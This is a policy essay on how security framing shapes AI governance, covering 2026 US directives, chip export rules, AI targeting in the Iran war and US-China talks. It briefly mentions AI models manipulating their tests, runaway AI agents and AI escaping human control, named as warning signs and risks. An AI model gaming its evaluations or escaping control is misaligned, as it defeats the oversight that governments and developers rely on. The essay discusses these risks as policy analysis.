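In their account, someone with authority, such as a president or a general, declares a deadly threat to something that must survive, usually the state, though it can also be a nation's identity or the environment. The speaker then has to convince an audience of legislators, voters or allied governments. If the audience accepts the claim, it will tolerate measures it would otherwise reject, such as emergency spending or secrecy. The theory describes how people come to treat an issue as a threat, whether or not the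 danger is real.

The main criticism of the theory is that it concentrates on dramatic declarations. Much security policy comes from routine work, such as processing export licences, which officials can do without persuading an audience. The theory also fits secret decisions poorly. The few British ministers who decided in 1947 to build an atomic bomb did not try to persuade parliament. The United States has mostly made AI policy in the routine way, through licences, contracts and classified tests.

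### How a security argument helps and hinders restraint

A security argument brings money and senior officials' attention, and a president can usually do more alone on security than on domestic regulation. Nixon, for example, ended the biological weapons programme without a vote in Congress.

But a security argument also gives officials a rival to beat and a reason to exempt the armed forces. It also leads to secrecy, which can hide mistakes, as it did when Air Force analysts overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation. Hatz also cites Ord, who found that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that even security that tight would give an AI project little extra time for safety research, because rivals would stay close behind.

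Which effect wins may depend on where officials think the danger lies. A simple rule would be that the argument favours restraint when they locate the danger in the technology or its spread, and speed when they locate it in a rival. The earlier cases mostly fit:

- McNamara thought the United States was at greater risk without a test ban, while the Joint Chiefs worried about Soviet advances and demanded safeguards.
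- The United States feared the spread of nuclear weapons and worked against it, while France feared the Soviet Union and built a bomb.
- Nixon's staff thought biological weapons were unpredictable and could cause a war to escalate, so he gave them up, but he kept nerve gas because the Soviet Union had it.
- The armed forces treated ozone loss itself as a security risk and helped to replace CFCs.

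Recombinant DNA doesn't test the rule, because the organisers at Asilomar kept security off the agenda.

An important exception is that fear of a rival can also lead officials to support a limit, if it binds the rival or preserves their own country's lead. Eisenhower's advisers, for example, expected a test ban to leave the United States ahead. The rule is also partly circular, because officials who already want to build a weapon have a reason to talk about rivals. It is therefore safer to use the rule to identify which arguments accompany which policies than to explain why governments adopt those policies.

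### American strategy since 2018

American strategy documents have mostly identified rival countries as the danger. The Defense Department's 2018 *National Defense Strategy* put competition with China and Russia first, and listed AI among the technologies needed to win future wars. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that the country was unprepared to compete. President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, directed security agencies to adopt AI faster, but a framework issued with it also prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*.

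In June 2026, Trump signed two directives in one week. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes them as a turn towards caution after a period when companies faced relatively few constraints.

The first, on 2 June, responded to a danger in the technology. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to create classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. This could slow a release slightly, but only if the developer agrees. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).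 AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* reports that Trump had put off an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. That worry may also explain the shorter period.

The second directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), came three days later and replaced NSM-25. It mainly aimed to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, but it also directed agencies to protect frontier models from theft. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, a vendor now needs the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a system during an operation, but it could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault, because the developer would need permission to change the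 military's copy.

Later measures kept to the voluntary approach. When the White House announced another executive order and an industry accord on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

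### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and other serious dangers, but said it would not focus on bias or free speech. The American centre concentrates on risks to national security, and its tasks include assessing rival countries' AI systems.

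Renaming the institutes narrowed their work, but may have helped them survive under governments that associated "safety" with overregulation. The institutes still have no power to stop a model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American centre's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not make the results public. The institutes have therefore neither restrained AI nor sped it up much, though their tests could support a later restriction.

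### Chip controls

Export controls are the most forceful American measure on AI, but they mainly target companies in China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with several reversals. Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting the same chips in data centres outside China.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold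 as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For Nvidia's H200, which can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

At 40 percent of top speed, 760 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for the most powerful models. Reaching 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about ten years. The rule therefore allows small projects but not the training of a frontier model. Regulators add up the capacity of data centres networked to work as one, so splitting a large job between them would not avoid the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the rule's threshold have 90 days to get a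 licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It formally removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025.

Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the best chip it may buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent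 says*, AsiaOne, 2026). If they catch up, the United States will no longer be able to put pressure on China by restricting chips.

So far, the controls have moved some Chinese computing abroad and probably slowed Chinese developers, while leaving American developers free to continue. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, as Amodei hopes, but nothing requires them to do so. Bessent wants them to keep the lead because he sees it as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

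### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had published no findings by late November, so AI's role remains unclear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had any role in the strike.

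The war shows that the military value of AI can outweigh concern about its risks. Three months after the war began, with the school strike still unexplained, Trump signed the memorandum directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China are the clearest case of officials treating the technology itself as the danger. The two countries discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026. They had met three times by November, with another meeting due in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

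| Meeting in 2026 | What they agreed on AI |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A new round of talks on AI safety |
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |
| Mid-December, Miami | Not yet held |

Some former American officials support US-China talks on AI on security grounds, arguing that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

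The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which may be difficult. Hatz cites Ding's study of American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information.

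As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding extends the 2024 nuclear pledge to other military uses. He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" actions and operations. If the understanding covers only major ones, it leaves out most individual strikes. Even a strict version might change little, since a human already made the final decision in the Iran strikes, according to Amodei. Nobody has announced a way to check compliance.

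Neither government has agreed to limit the training of frontier models. When Trump accepted the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

### Limits that do not depend on trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, who has led international work against money laundering, argues that the two countries can agree on limits without trusting each other. She proposes that they choose warning signs in advance instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit on AI development. These could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden rise in computing use. If the signs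 showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

Unlike a fixed limit on computation, this approach would cost companies little until a warning sign appeared, and it would not become obsolete as training methods improved. But most of the signs appear inside companies, where a foreign government can't see them. Outside evaluators in American laboratories would not reassure Beijing unless it trusted them. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating expensive enough, and likely enough to be found, that complying is the better choice. Computing use is the easiest sign for outsiders to check, so an agreement might have to start there.

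Deterrence is another possibility. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that would use the threat of sabotage to stop any one country from dominating through superintelligent AI. It would need neither trust nor inspectors, but a government that misread its rival's progress could start a war. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

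### Whether to make the security argument

People who want limits on AI have good reasons to use the security argument. Congress has passed no general AI law, but a president can restrict exports and access without one. The November chip rule and the June suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models both took effect that way. The argument can also persuade officials who dislike regulation. Trump began his term by telling officials to undo his predecessor's AI rules, but he later ordered tests of frontier models because of the risk of cyberattacks. A government that distrusts its rival can still fear an AI system that neither of them can control.

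The opposing case begins with the same two measures, because both restricted foreigners, while measures aimed at American developers have been voluntary. A stricter rule would have to overcome the Treasury's objection in September that the United States can't pause because China won't. Classified tests also keep evidence from independent scientists, whose public agreement was useful in the ozone negotiations. Exempting the armed forces would leave out some of the uses in which a mistake is most likely to kill people.

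The critics have the stronger argument so far, but much depends on which danger an official names. Warning that AI could escape human control gives the government a reason to restrict every developer, including American ones, while warning that China could get ahead gives it a reason to leave American developers alone. Bessent has made versions of both arguments, but only the second has led to binding rules.
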